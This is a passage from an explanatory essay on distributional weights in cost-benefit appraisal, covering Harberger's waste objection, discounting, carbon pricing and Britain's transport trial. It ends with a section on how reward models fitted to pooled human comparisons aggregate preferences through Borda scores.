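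If the levees cost the same and the same taxpayers fund them, the second is the better choice. But the scores alone don't show whether either levee is worth building. Multiplying the scores by a reference income turns them back into dollars, but the amount depends on which reference income the appraiser picks. The second levee's benefits come to $13.5 million at a reference income of $75,000 and $9 million at $50,000. If the levee costs $10 million and the appraiser leaves that cost unweighted, its benefits exceed its cost at $75,000 but not at $50,000.

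The appraiser can avoid this by weighting the cost the same way as the benefits. Whether a levee passes then depends on the taxpayers' incomes and no longer on the reference income.

| Who pays the $10 million | Weighted cost | Richer community's levee (70) | Poorer community's levee (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households on $50,000 | 200 | Fails | Fails |
| Households on $75,000 | 133 | Fails | Passes |
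| Households on $150,000 | 67 | Passes | Passes |

An agency with a fixed budget can rank projects by weighted benefits per dollar without knowing who paid the taxes, as long as the same taxpayers fund them all. To decide whether a project justifies the tax, it also needs to know how much the taxpayers earn.

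## The dispute over using distributional weights

Economists have written in favour of distributional weights since the 1950s, and the World Bank used them for a time. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, adds that American government analysts had rarely, if ever, used them. Many opponents agree that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but doubt that project appraisal is the right place to act on that.

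### How much waste a weight allows

The American economist Arnold Harberger made the best-known case against distributional weights in 1978. He argued that using them leads appraisers to approve transfers from rich to poor even when most of the value is lost on the way. He illustrated this with ice cream that melts as it is carried by camel from a rich oasis to a poor one.

Suppose a scheme costs a richer household £100 and brings a smaller benefit to a poorer one. The table shows how much of the £100 the scheme can waste and still break even on the weighted total. This amount depends on the gap between the households' incomes and on mu, the elasticity of marginal utility.

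| Richer household's income | Waste allowed, mu = 1 | Waste allowed, mu = 1.3 | Waste allowed, mu = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the poorer household's | £50 | £59 | £65 |
| Four times | £75 | £84 | £88 |
| Eight times | £88 | £93 | £96 |

Capping the weights still allows a lot of waste. Acland and Greenberg keep theirs between 0.5 and 5, so a pound at the top weight counts ten times as much as a pound at the bottom. A scheme that moves money from the lowest-weighted people to the highest-weighted could therefore waste £90 of every £100 and still break even in the appraisal.

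Harberger also pointed out that the final gains and losses depend on how buyers and sellers respond to prices, so the best policy under distributional weights may look odd and might even include an income tax with lower rates for the rich. Adler replies that welfare economists are committed to a way of judging policies, not to any particular policy, so they can accept surprising results. On waste, he says that "efficiency costs" are costs only according to the unweighted sum of gains and losses, which he rejects.

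The second reply overlooks that somebody could have eaten the melted ice cream, whichever sum the appraiser prefers. Suppose a scheme takes £100 from a richer household and delivers £20 to a poorer one. If the £20 adds more to the poorer household's wellbeing than the £100 adds to the richer one's, the scheme is better than doing nothing. But a scheme that delivered £60 of the same £100 would be better still, and an appraiser who compares each scheme only with doing nothing will miss this. The waste argument is strongest when a government has a cheaper way to help the same people, most obviously through the tax system.

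### Leaving redistribution to taxes

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that governments should pursue their distributional aims through taxes and choose projects without weights. Suppose a city has equal numbers of rich and poor households and can lay out a new park in two ways.

| | Value to each rich household | Value to each poor household | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
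| Plan A | £100 | £40 | £140 |
| Plan B | £60 | £60 | £120 |

If the rich households have twice the income of the poor ones and mu is 1.3, plan B has the higher weighted total. But the city could choose plan A, raise each rich household's tax by £40 and cut each poor household's by £20. Every household would then be £60 better off, as under plan B, and the city would have £20 left over for each pair of households.

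Higher taxes on the rich discourage people from earning more, but plan B discourages them just as much and also produces a less valuable park. Under plan A without the tax change, a household that moves from the poor group to the rich one gets £60 more value from the park. Under plan B, or plan A with the tax change, it gets nothing extra. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument about legal rules in 1994, and it also applies to projects.

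The argument assumes that households with the same income value the park equally. If one poor household lives beside the park and another lives across the city, a tax based on income can't give each of them what plan B would. The argument also assumes that the city changes the tax. Otherwise, plan A leaves each poor household £20 worse off than plan B would.

Zachary Liscow, an American legal scholar, presses this last point in *Redistribution for Realists* (2022), arguing that legislators do not adjust taxes to offset the effects of each policy, and that many voters who dislike redistribution through taxes accept it in other forms, such as public services. In any case, an official in a transport ministry cannot change income tax. These points considerably weaken the tax argument as advice to appraisers, although they don't affect its logic.

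Nathaniel Hendren (2020) showed that the tax argument itself leads to weights if taxes change behaviour. When a government taxes high earners to give money to low earners, high earners report less income, and low earners may work less if the extra support shrinks as they earn more. Moving a dollar therefore costs more than a dollar. Using American tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimated that a dollar of benefit to the poor is worth about $1.50 to $2 of benefit to the rich, because the government could convert one into the other by making taxes less progressive. Economists call weights derived this way *inverse-optimum weights*, because they would make the existing tax schedule the best one.

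On these figures, a project that costs a rich household $100 should deliver at least $50 to $67 to a poor one, because the tax system could transfer that much at the same cost. This limit on waste is much tighter than the one in the table above. The figures also imply that even an economist who cares only about efficiency should apply distributional weights.

A project that delivers $30 to a household with a quarter of the rich household's income raises total wellbeing when mu is 1.3, but it fails Hendren's test. If the government would otherwise redistribute through taxes, the appraiser should reject the project. If the government would otherwise do nothing, rejecting the project means the poor household gets nothing. What the government would do depends on politics and can't be determined from Hendren's weights. The weights also take the existing tax schedule as given, whether or not it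 is fair.

### Who chooses the numbers

Hammitt's point that someone has to judge the elasticity leads to another objection, that the weights are arbitrary. Adler agrees that choosing weights requires value judgements, but he argues that economists can do it in a disciplined way. In his example, a policy raises Jim's wellbeing from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25. A utilitarian rejects the policy because total wellbeing falls, while someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off approves it. The prioritarian rule switches from rejecting the policy to approving it when its parameter, gamma, reaches about 1.6. People who disagree about the policy can at least see which value judgement they disagree about.

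The example assumes known levels of wellbeing, which nobody can measure directly. But Adler argues that the unweighted sum does not match any plausible rule for comparing how well people's lives go, so an official who uses it has also made a moral choice, and one that is hard to defend.

Officials may still prefer unweighted appraisal because it gives them one number fewer to manipulate. Suppose a project would bring £40 million to households on half the median income and cost £100 million to taxpayers on the median. Freeman and Groom consider any elasticity from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain, which puts the weighted benefit between £80 million and £113 million. The project fails at 1.3, the British figure, and passes at 1.4, the figure American officials chose in 2023. A department that could pick its elasticity after seeing the result could therefore approve or reject the project. And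 if one department used weights and another did not, ministers could not compare their projects on the same basis.

A finance ministry can deal with much of this by fixing the elasticity for everyone. Freeman and Groom take the same approach to discount rates, which they think departments should not set for themselves. As a further safeguard, HM Treasury requires analysts who use weights to show the unweighted result as well. It also tells them not to use benefit-cost ratios to compare proposals with different objectives, so in principle Britain has less comparability to lose, although in practice a road and a hospital still compete for the same money.

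Analysts would still have some discretion. The British formula uses the median income of the group affected, and analysts have to decide which group that is. For a new tram stop, the median income of the district may be very different from that of the passengers. But analysts already have discretion over traffic forecasts and construction costs, and they still include those in appraisals.

Another objection to weights is that analysts must find out who gains and who loses. Adler thinks this objection has little force now that large datasets and detailed economic models are available. That seems optimistic for transport, where researchers have struggled even to record travellers' incomes. The British trial of weights gives a better idea of how hard it is to identify who gains and who loses.

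### Richer people later and richer people now

Governments that reject weights between people alive today often apply something similar between generations. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in February, sets out the formula behind the British discount rate at that time:

discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + mu × growth

3.5% = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%)

Pure time preference is impatience, and catastrophic risk allows for disasters that could wipe out a project's benefits. The last term is the *wealth effect*. If people's consumption grows by 2% a year and mu is 1, an extra pound matters about 2% less each year. After thirty years the average person consumes 1.8 times as much, and the wealth effect alone reduces the value of an extra pound to 55p.

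Adler observes that the discount rate works as a kind of distributional weight. It reduces the value of a pound that goes to a future person with 1.8 times today's average income, but an unweighted appraisal counts the pound in full if it goes to someone who has that income today.

The wealth effect in the discount rate is a crude distributional weight because it treats everyone in the future as having the average income. Suppose the average income is £40,000 now and £72,500 in thirty years, when a flood barrier protects a household with half the average, about £36,000. That household is poorer than the average person today, so if mu is 1 and the other parts of the discount rate are set aside, a £1 benefit to it should count as £1.10. The wealth effect reduces that to 55p. If the appraiser also gives the household a distributional weight of 2 for having half the average income, the benefit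 counts as £1.10 again.

This works only if the discount rate and the weight use the same elasticity, but in Britain the discount rate used 1 and the weights used 1.3. The household's pound would therefore have counted as £1.36, whereas using 1.3 for both would have given £1.14. The Treasury assumed 1 even though its discounting guidance listed the source of the 1.3, a study by Layard and his colleagues, as evidence on the elasticity.

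Using the same mu for discounting as for distributional weights would not have pleased everyone who wants more weight for the disadvantaged, because it would also have reduced the value placed on future benefits. If an extra pound matters much less to richer people, it also matters much less to richer descendants. With mu at 1.3, the old formula would have given a discount rate of 4.1%, and £1,000 in thirty years would have been worth £300 today instead of £356.

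The 2026 review of the discount rate recommended a single elasticity for both purposes.

| | Before the review | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity in the discount rate | 1 | 1.25 |
| Elasticity in distributional weights | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wealth effect | 2% | 1.875% |
| Discount rate, first thirty years | 3.5% | 3% |

HM Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the government cut the headline rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new rate does not by itself imply the new elasticity, because the old formula also gives exactly 3% if mu stays at 1 and only growth falls to 1.5%. Freeman and Groom reached 3% differently, by adding 1% for the risk of a typical project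 to a risk-free rate of 2%.

The treatment of health raises the same issue. Before the October revision, the Treasury's lower discount rate for health left out the wealth effect. Freeman and Groom would instead let the money value of health rise over time and discount it like everything else. If the value rises by 2% a year and the wealth effect is also 2%, the two cancel. Whether they do depends on how fast willingness to pay rises with income, as does the cancellation that American officials assumed for the value of a statistical life. Freeman and Groom want researchers to measure this relationship for Britain.

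A government can avoid the charge of inconsistency by basing its discount rate on what private investors earn, as American guidance has done, because it then makes no explicit claim about how much a pound matters to richer people. For Britain the two methods currently give similar rates, since the review found that inflation-linked government bonds yielded about 2%. A defender of the usual practice could also say that taxes can redistribute between people alive today but not between generations, though this is only partly true because governments can borrow and leave future taxpayers to repay the debt.

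### What governments have done

The United States briefly changed its position. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on appraising them. The new version allowed but did not require agencies to weight gains and losses by income, with an elasticity of 1.4. Liscow had recently been the office's chief economist. Viscusi objected that the owners of a cheap house would rather have cash than very expensive protection, which was in effect Harberger's argument applied to the new guidance.

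The revision lasted just over a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, but Adler notes that it contains no discussion of weights.

Britain has allowed weights for much longer, and HM Treasury kept them in the February 2026 edition of the Green Book. If a project's effects on different groups are small, analysts need only describe them. If the effects are significant, analysts should estimate each group's costs and benefits, and may do so in unweighted pounds. If redistribution is one of the project's aims, or the effects are very large, they should estimate the effects on people's welfare. Before calculating weights, they adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, since a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family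 of four does.

The Dutch government's general guidance, which Gerbert Romijn and Gusta Renes wrote in 2013, leaves the weighting to politicians. Analysts add up unweighted euros and separately report the gains and losses for different groups. This keeps contested weights out of the total, but a minister may still look only at the total.

### Weights in the price of carbon

Weights make an especially large difference to the *social cost of carbon*, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Much of that damage will occur in countries far poorer than those that produced most past emissions. The tax argument is weakest here, because no world government can tax the winners and compensate the losers.

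Suppose a tonne does $10 of damage in a rich country and $10 in a poor one with a tenth of the income, and mu is 1. The unweighted cost is $20. If an economist measures the damage in dollars to people in the rich country, the poor country's $10 counts as $100 and the total is $110. If she measures it in dollars to people in the poor country, the rich country's $10 counts as $1 and the total is $11.

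Real estimates are just as sensitive. David Anthoff, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Tol (2009) found that weighting for income substantially raised the social cost of carbon, but that the figure could vary about a hundredfold depending on which region's income they used as the reference.

As with the levees, the choice of reference income doesn't change the decision if the economist weights the costs too. In the example, if the rich country can avoid a tonne for $50, the cut is worthwhile at either reference income, because the weighted cost is $50 against a benefit of $110, or $5 against $11. If the poor country pays the $50, the cut is not worthwhile at either, because the weighted cost is $500 against $110, or $50 against $11. An equity-weighted price is therefore misleading when people apply it without considering who will pay.

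Germany's federal environment agency publishes carbon costs that include equity weights. In the third edition of its guidance, the central figure for a tonne emitted in 2016 was €180. British officials adopted an equity-weighted figure in 2002, of about £70 per tonne of carbon, or £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 2009 they have based their carbon prices on the cost of meeting emissions targets, so they no longer have to value damage in poor countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency included that damage in its 2023 estimate of $190 a tonne, but did not apply equity weights.

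## The British trial of weights in transport appraisal

HM Treasury allows distributional weights, but no country's transport guidance appears to use them. Britain's Department for Transport has come closest. In 2023 its officials wrote a method for adding weights to transport appraisal. Batley and Dekker (2023) checked the method's formulas in *Review of DfT's Technical Paper*, part of an audit by the University of Leeds and the engineering firm Arup. The officials then drafted a version for the 2025 spending review and tried it on a road, a railway and some hypothetical fare cuts. Batley and a team from Leeds and the consultancy Systra reviewed the results in a report the department published in May 2026. They found the case for weights persuasive in principle but saw serious practical obstacles.

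### Weighting trips without knowing who makes them

HM Treasury's method works best for programmes such as welfare payments, where officials know roughly who will benefit and what those people earn. Transport models forecast trips by start and end point, and usually by mode and purpose, but very rarely by the traveller's income.

The department's officials therefore used the type of trip as a stand-in for income. The two are related. In National Travel Survey data from 2002 to 2023, the richest fifth of people made 2.2 times as many trips as car drivers as the poorest fifth, and their average drive was 1.7 times as long. Outside London, the richest fifth made about a quarter as many bus trips as the poorest fifth.

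For each trip in the survey, the officials predicted what the traveller would pay to save an hour and multiplied it by the weight for that traveller's income. They then averaged the results for each type of trip, such as car commutes of under 50 km, giving longer trips more influence:

weighted value of time = sum of (distance × weight × what the traveller would pay) / sum of distances

Suppose two travellers make equally long trips of the same type. One would pay £5 to save an hour and has a weight of 2, and the other would pay £15 and has a weight of 0.5. Their weighted values are £10 and £7.50, so the average is £8.75. An appraiser would value every hour saved on trips of that type at £8.75.

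This shortcut takes little extra work because appraisers can apply it to the results of models they already have. But it applies the weights to a national sample of travellers, who may be quite different from the people who use a particular scheme. Batley and Dekker point out that in a scheme for Leeds, every traveller making the same type of trip would get the same value, whether rich or poor.

### What happened to the road, the railway and the fares

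| Proposal | Measure | Usual method | With weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A428 road | Total benefits | £555m | £541m | −2.5% |
| Transpennine railway upgrade | Total benefits | £5,767m | £6,452m | +11.9% |
| Rail fare cut (hypothetical) | Benefit-cost ratio | 6.2 | 7.4 | about +20% |
| Bus fare cut (hypothetical) | Benefit-cost ratio | 2.5 | 4.1 | about +65% |

The extra £685 million for the railway is nearly twice the cost of either of two recent tram lines in Manchester. This figure would have been smaller if the officials had also applied weights to drivers, who benefit when other people switch to the train.

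The weighted values of time behind these results, in pounds per hour at 2014 prices, differ a great deal between modes.

| | Commuting | Other non-work trips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value, all modes | £11.28 | £5.31 |
| Car | £10.85 | £5.01 |
| Rail | £9.70 | £12.73 |
| Bus | £4.79 | £5.54 |
| Other public transport | £6.35 | £6.00 |

On the railway, a large increase for leisure passengers outweighed a reduction for commuters. The total for the road, the A428, hardly changed, but this road is unusual. About half of its benefits to car commuters come from trips of over 50 km, and Batley estimates that only about 1% of car commutes are that long.

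The reviewers' own figures suggest that roads with more short trips would lose from the weights, although the reviewers thought such roads might gain. The weighted value of time for car commuters is £10.25 an hour on trips under 50 km, £12.22 on trips of 50 to 100 km and £14.27 on longer ones. A road used mainly for short commutes would therefore lose more than the A428 did. The amount travellers would pay to save an hour rises with distance faster than the average weight falls, so weights meant to help poorer people end up favouring long trips, which richer people make more often.

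### Why the bus lane fails

Suppose a bus lane saves bus commuters 2,000 hours but car commuters lose 1,500. With the standard value, the net saving of 500 hours is worth about £5,600. With the weighted values, bus commuters gain £9,580 and car commuters lose £16,275, a net loss of about £6,700. To break even, the bus lane would have to save bus commuters 2.3 minutes for every minute that car commuters lose. Batley warns that opponents of bus lanes could use such figures to argue for removing existing ones, which would cost little.

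The officials' weighted value of time for bus commuters is less than half their figure for car commuters, though the formula for the weights would lead most people to expect it to be higher. A bus commuter with half a car commuter's income has a weight 2.46 times as large. In the officials' analysis of car commuting, the value of time rose with income at an elasticity of 0.6, so she would pay about two thirds as much to save an hour. Her weighted value should therefore be about 1.6 times the car commuter's.

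This can happen only if the model predicts that bus commuters would pay very little. If their average weight were 1.6, for instance, a weighted value of £4.79 would mean they would pay only about £3 to save an hour. The bus lane fails because the officials replaced the standard value with what bus commuters would pay, and the weights make up only part of the difference. Without weights, it would look even worse.

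Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues note that bus passengers' values of time stay low even after adjusting for income, so an hour may really matter less to them. One explanation is that people with time to spare choose the bus.

The model also gives low values of time to cheap, slow trips, which include many bus trips. The officials' analysis implies that, for car commuters with the same income, the value of time is 57% lower on a trip that costs half as much and takes twice as long. People may choose cheap, slow trips because they have plenty of time or because they are short of money. The weights can correct for a shortage of money only if the survey records incomes accurately.

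The income data are poor. About 40% of households in the National Travel Survey have no recorded income, so statisticians fill in an estimate. The officials' own results also suggest a problem. If the value of time rises with income at an elasticity of 0.6 and the weight falls at 1.3, the weighted value should fall at 0.7, but the officials found that it fell at only 0.2. At that rate, halving someone's income raises the weighted value by 15% instead of 62%. Batley and Dekker criticise the officials for using inconsistent measures of income and for leaving out variables that affect the value of time.

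Even so, Batley considers the errors in the income data modest compared with the changes for bus and rail. People's choice of mode is therefore more likely to be the main cause, though nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

The reviewers also object that a bus lane which saves 500 hours overall makes the transport network more efficient. But this counts everyone's hours equally. If car commuters are in more of a hurry, the lane could save time and still lower total wellbeing. The British data can't show whether this is the case, because they don't separate the effect of a mode of travel from that of the people who use it. They are therefore too weak a basis for removing a bus lane.

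Cutting bus fares avoids the problem. The saving is already in pounds, so appraisers need only the weight and not the low value of time. The same weights that lower the bus lane's ratio therefore raise the fare cut's ratio from 2.5 to 4.1. A city might conclude that it should cut fares instead of speeding up its buses. But the reviewers expect few schemes to benefit, because promoters could not include fare subsidies in the business case for a major scheme until the fare caps introduced during the Covid pandemic.

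The weights could also shift money between levels of government. They favour railways and long-distance roads, which are mostly national projects, over the buses, trams and local roads that local authorities promote. The reviewers expected this to worry local authorities.

### What the averages hide

Chorlton and Didsbury are prosperous suburbs about 5 km from the centre of Manchester. Their residents have short journeys to well-paid jobs, but the shortcut treats short journeys as a sign of low income. A scheme for these suburbs would get the same weights as one for a poor district at the same distance, even with much finer distance bands.

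The shortcut only changes how much bus passengers' time counts relative to things like noise or building costs, so it can't help a city choose between a bus route through rich suburbs and one through poor ones.

The shortcut can also lead appraisers to value time and money inconsistently. Suppose a faster service saves an hour for each of the two travellers who would pay £5 and £15 to save one, and the operator raises their respective fares by those amounts. Neither is better or worse off. But an appraiser using the shortcut values the two hours at £8.75 each, or £17.50 in total, and multiplies the £20 in extra fares by the average weight of 1.25 to get £25. The appraiser therefore records a net loss of £7.50.

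People who change mode cause another difficulty. If a bus commuter switches to a new railway, the weighted value of her time rises from £4.79 to £9.70 an hour, even though her income hasn't changed. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues raise this problem for the unweighted values too, using the reopening of the railway to Dartmoor as an example.

Some of the regional results look wrong. The East of England has the third-highest median income among the British regions and nations, yet its car and bus commuters did best under the weights in the reviewers' ranking. In South East and South West England, the value for car commutes of over 100 km was lower than for those of 50 to 100 km, the reverse of the national pattern. The reviewers suspect that the survey contains too few trips to support such fine divisions, and some combinations of region, mode and distance contained no trips.

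### Weighting by income group instead

The reviewers would prefer to divide travellers by income. Appraisers would forecast trips separately for each income group, value them at what that group would pay, and apply the weight only after adding up all of the group's gains and losses:

weighted benefit = sum over income groups of weight × (value of time × hours saved + money saved + other benefits)

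In the example with the higher fares, the first traveller's net gain is 2 × (£5 − £5) and the second's is 0.5 × (£15 − £15), so the total is correctly zero. The results would also show directly how much rich and poor travellers gained or lost, which the shortcut cannot do.

Few British transport models separate travellers by income. Around 25 years ago, several cities built models with income groups to study road charges, but most abandoned them when interest in charging faded. London kept its version, which takes seven days to run. National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main roads, has a model of the South East that takes four days with three income groups and a day and a half without. A business case needs many runs to cover different years, options and assumptions.

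Even these models depend partly on guesswork about local incomes. The British census has never asked about income, and the best household survey covers about 0.06% of households and reaches only about a third of the small areas for which statisticians estimate average incomes. London's modellers could produce satisfactory results by income only for commuting, so they used those results for other trips. The reviewers' approach is better in principle than the shortcut, but achieving its full advantage would require far better data than Britain has.

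### The traveller may not keep the benefit

A faster railway line may benefit commuters at first, but the gains may later go to their landlords through higher rents or to their employers through lower wages. Firms that save on business travel may keep the savings as profit or pass them on to customers through lower prices. Economists call this transfer of benefits *pass-through*.

Who ends up with the money matters little while appraisers count every pound equally, but once they use weights, they have to decide who that is. Batley reports the department's provisional weights and shares.

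| Who ends up with the benefit | Weight | Commuting | Leisure | Business travel and wider economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers and workers | 1.00 | 74% | 87% | 15% |
| Owners of land and capital | 0.76 | 26% | 13% | 27% |
| Consumers, through lower prices | 1.09 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Government | 0.94 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Owners of land and capital have the lowest weight because they tend to be richer. Lower prices matter more to poorer households. The government's weight is slightly below 1, on the argument that extra revenue leads to lower taxes, which mostly help better-off people.

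The weight of 1.00 is for travellers in general. Where the officials had a weight for a particular type of trip, they applied it to the share of the benefit that travellers keep. If a group of poor commuters has a weight of 1.6 and keeps 74% of the benefit, and the remaining 26% has a weight of 0.76, the overall weight is 0.74 × 1.6 + 0.26 × 0.76, or about 1.4. Pass-through therefore removes about a third of the extra weight above 1.00 that those commuters would otherwise get.

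The reviewers thought the weights looked reasonable but could not tell how the officials had arrived at the shares. They looked for better figures in DELTA, a computer model of how transport affects where people and firms locate. It forecasts rents but not wages or consumer prices, and it treats every household as a tenant. In the one comparison they could make, its measure of the benefits was about a third higher than the usual one, so appraisers can't simply copy its shares.

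Models of this kind can still reveal losses that an ordinary appraisal misses. Suppose better commuter trains push up rents and house prices in a suburb. A retired tenant who has to move pays more for her next home there and gains nothing from the trains. A retired homeowner gains from the higher price, but the next buyer pays for it. An appraisal that looks only at travellers leaves out both the tenant and the homeowner.

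### The advice to the department

Batley recommends that the department first decide which projects and effects to weight, and how the results should influence decisions. Suppose weighting lowers one project's benefit-cost ratio from 4.0 to 3.5 and raises another's from 3.0 to 3.5. The department has no rule for choosing between them. It also sorts projects into value-for-money categories, from very poor to very high, using thresholds designed for unweighted ratios.

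The reviewers go further and argue that weighted ratios can only rank projects, not show whether one is good enough to build. That seems too strong, since they also accept that a weighted ratio above 1 means a project raises social welfare, at least if the weights are right. But they have good reason to warn against reading a rise in the ratio from 2.5 to 4.1 as an improvement in the project, since only the method has changed.

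They want the department to encourage models that separate income groups and to study pass-through further. The next national study of travel time should report values for each income group, ideally for each tenth or fifth of the population.

If the department keeps the shortcut, the reviewers want it to check whether its survey represents the incomes of people making each type of trip. They also want it to apply the method to every scheme submitted since the previous spending review, to see which funding decisions would change. They expect some bus lanes in large cities outside London would lose support. The department should then compare the shortcut both with weights by income group and with its current practice, which is to use standard values and describe separately who gains and loses.

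Ministries elsewhere have been cautious too. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues report that a Dutch working group recently considered weights and advised against them. It expected that even showing the effects on each income group separately would be difficult.

Britain's Department for Transport published the review on 28 May 2026. The accompanying page, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), presents it as research and announces no change to the guidance.

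## How training on human comparisons adds up preferences

British transport officials had to choose distributional weights before applying them, so reviewers could examine the choice. Developers who fit a reward model to many people's comparisons don't choose weights, but their fitting procedure still settles disagreements by a definite rule, which removes much of the difference between weak and strong preferences.

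### One set of scores for everyone

AI researchers usually describe one person's choice between two chatbot answers with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the logit model from the travel surveys and from reward fitting, applied here to one person's utilities. The chance that the person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their utility for A and their utility for B. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, lists choices between ways of travelling in cities among the early uses of such models.

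As with the commuters, a larger gap can mean that someone cares more or that they choose more consistently. From here on, we assume that everyone is equally consistent, so that the gap measures strength of preference.

In standard training, as *PEBS* (2026) describes it, developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them and fit one score to each answer. The share of people who choose A is then the average of each person's chance of choosing it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of people who each follow the formula does not generally follow it as a group, so the fitted scores must be a compromise.

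### Average win rates

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, in this compromise, the scores rank answers by their *Borda score*. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in eighteenth-century France. The proof assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and can give every answer whatever score fits best.

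Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their novel is any good, and it can give a blunt, a tactful or a vague answer. (The percentages are invented.)

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to tactful | Preferred to vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | | 75% | 57.5% |
| Vague | 40% | 25% | | 32.5% |

The best-fitting scores put the blunt answer 0.07 above the tactful one and 0.77 above the vague one. They predict that 52% of people prefer blunt to tactful, 68% prefer blunt to vague and 67% prefer tactful to vague. All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual average. For example, the blunt answer's predicted win rates of 52% and 68% average 60%, and so do its actual win rates.

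The theorem holds because of these averages. When the fit is as good as possible, no change to a single score can improve it, so each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so it also has a higher actual average.

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour answers that many people find acceptable and penalise divisive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups of readers. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. On the utilities they assume, long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. But the medium summary gets the highest Borda score, because it beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%. A medium summary may be a sensible default when a system can't tell its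 readers apart, but it gives these readers less utility on average.

### Sixty against forty

Now suppose 60% of people prefer A to B with a strength of 2, and 40% prefer B to A with a strength of 5. A's supporters choose it 88.1% of the time, and B's supporters choose A only 0.7% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.53

so A gets the higher score. But the average utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.8, so people would be better off on average with B.

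| Strength of the 60% who prefer A | Strength of the 40% who prefer B | Share of choices for A | Average utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 53% | B by 0.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 53% | B by 18.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 44% | B by 1.4 |

Making B's supporters care ten times as much changes almost nothing, because they already choose B nearly every time. Strength does matter when it is low. If A's supporters prefer A with a strength of only 1, they choose B more than a quarter of the time, and B wins. So unlike majority voting, the rule takes some account of strength, but differences among strong preferences barely affect the result.

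A developer who sees only that 53% of choices went to A can't detect the problem, because the same percentage would appear if everyone preferred A with a strength of about 0.125, and then A would be the better answer. More anonymous comparisons would only make the 53% estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two people and two answers.

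Adding up what people would pay goes wrong in a different way, because poorer people offer less for a preference of the same strength. If everyone had the same income and would pay £1 for each unit of strength, 100 people would offer a total of £120 for A and £200 for B, and an appraiser would correctly choose B. But if B's supporters had half the income of A's, and the elasticity of marginal utility were 1.3, they would pay only about 41p a unit. Their offers would total £81, and A would win. Comparisons avoid this bias because a poor person's choice counts as much as a rich person's, but they understate strong preferences even when everyone earns the same.

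Sometimes people care strongly about an answer because they are poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but some students may never learn how they could afford college.

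The compression can also be useful because it limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Appraisal offers less of this protection, because one very rich objector can be willing to pay more than all the residents of a street combined.

### When an answer appears twice

Borda scores depend on which alternatives people see. Suppose the developers add a second vague answer about the novel, worded slightly differently from the first.

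| Answer | Average win rate with one vague answer | Average win rate with two |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Vague | 32.5% | 38.3% |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but the tactful answer now has the highest score because it does well against vague answers and there are now more of them. Most people still prefer the blunt answer to each of the others.

Language models often phrase one answer in many ways, so developers can easily end up with near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to them and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. If the two vague answers each counted for half, the blunt answer would win again. The correction depends on how the developers choose to measure similarity. The researchers tested the correction on one prompt, using language models in place of human judges,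 and found that near-duplicates changed the standard scores considerably more than the corrected ones.

Even without duplicates, developers can change the winner by showing some answers more often than others. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. One of the two gets the higher fitted score when a third answer makes up 2% of the sample, and the other does when the third answer makes up 4%. Unlimited data would not fix this, because a Borda score depends by definition on how often each answer is sampled, whereas average utility depends only on the people and the answers.

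### How much average utility can be lost

Even if comparisons can't always identify the best answer, a method might still avoid very bad ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with *distortion*, a term from voting theory:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained system

The distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach for any population of users. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as possible. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is *k* times the difference in utility. A larger *k* means people choose more consistently.

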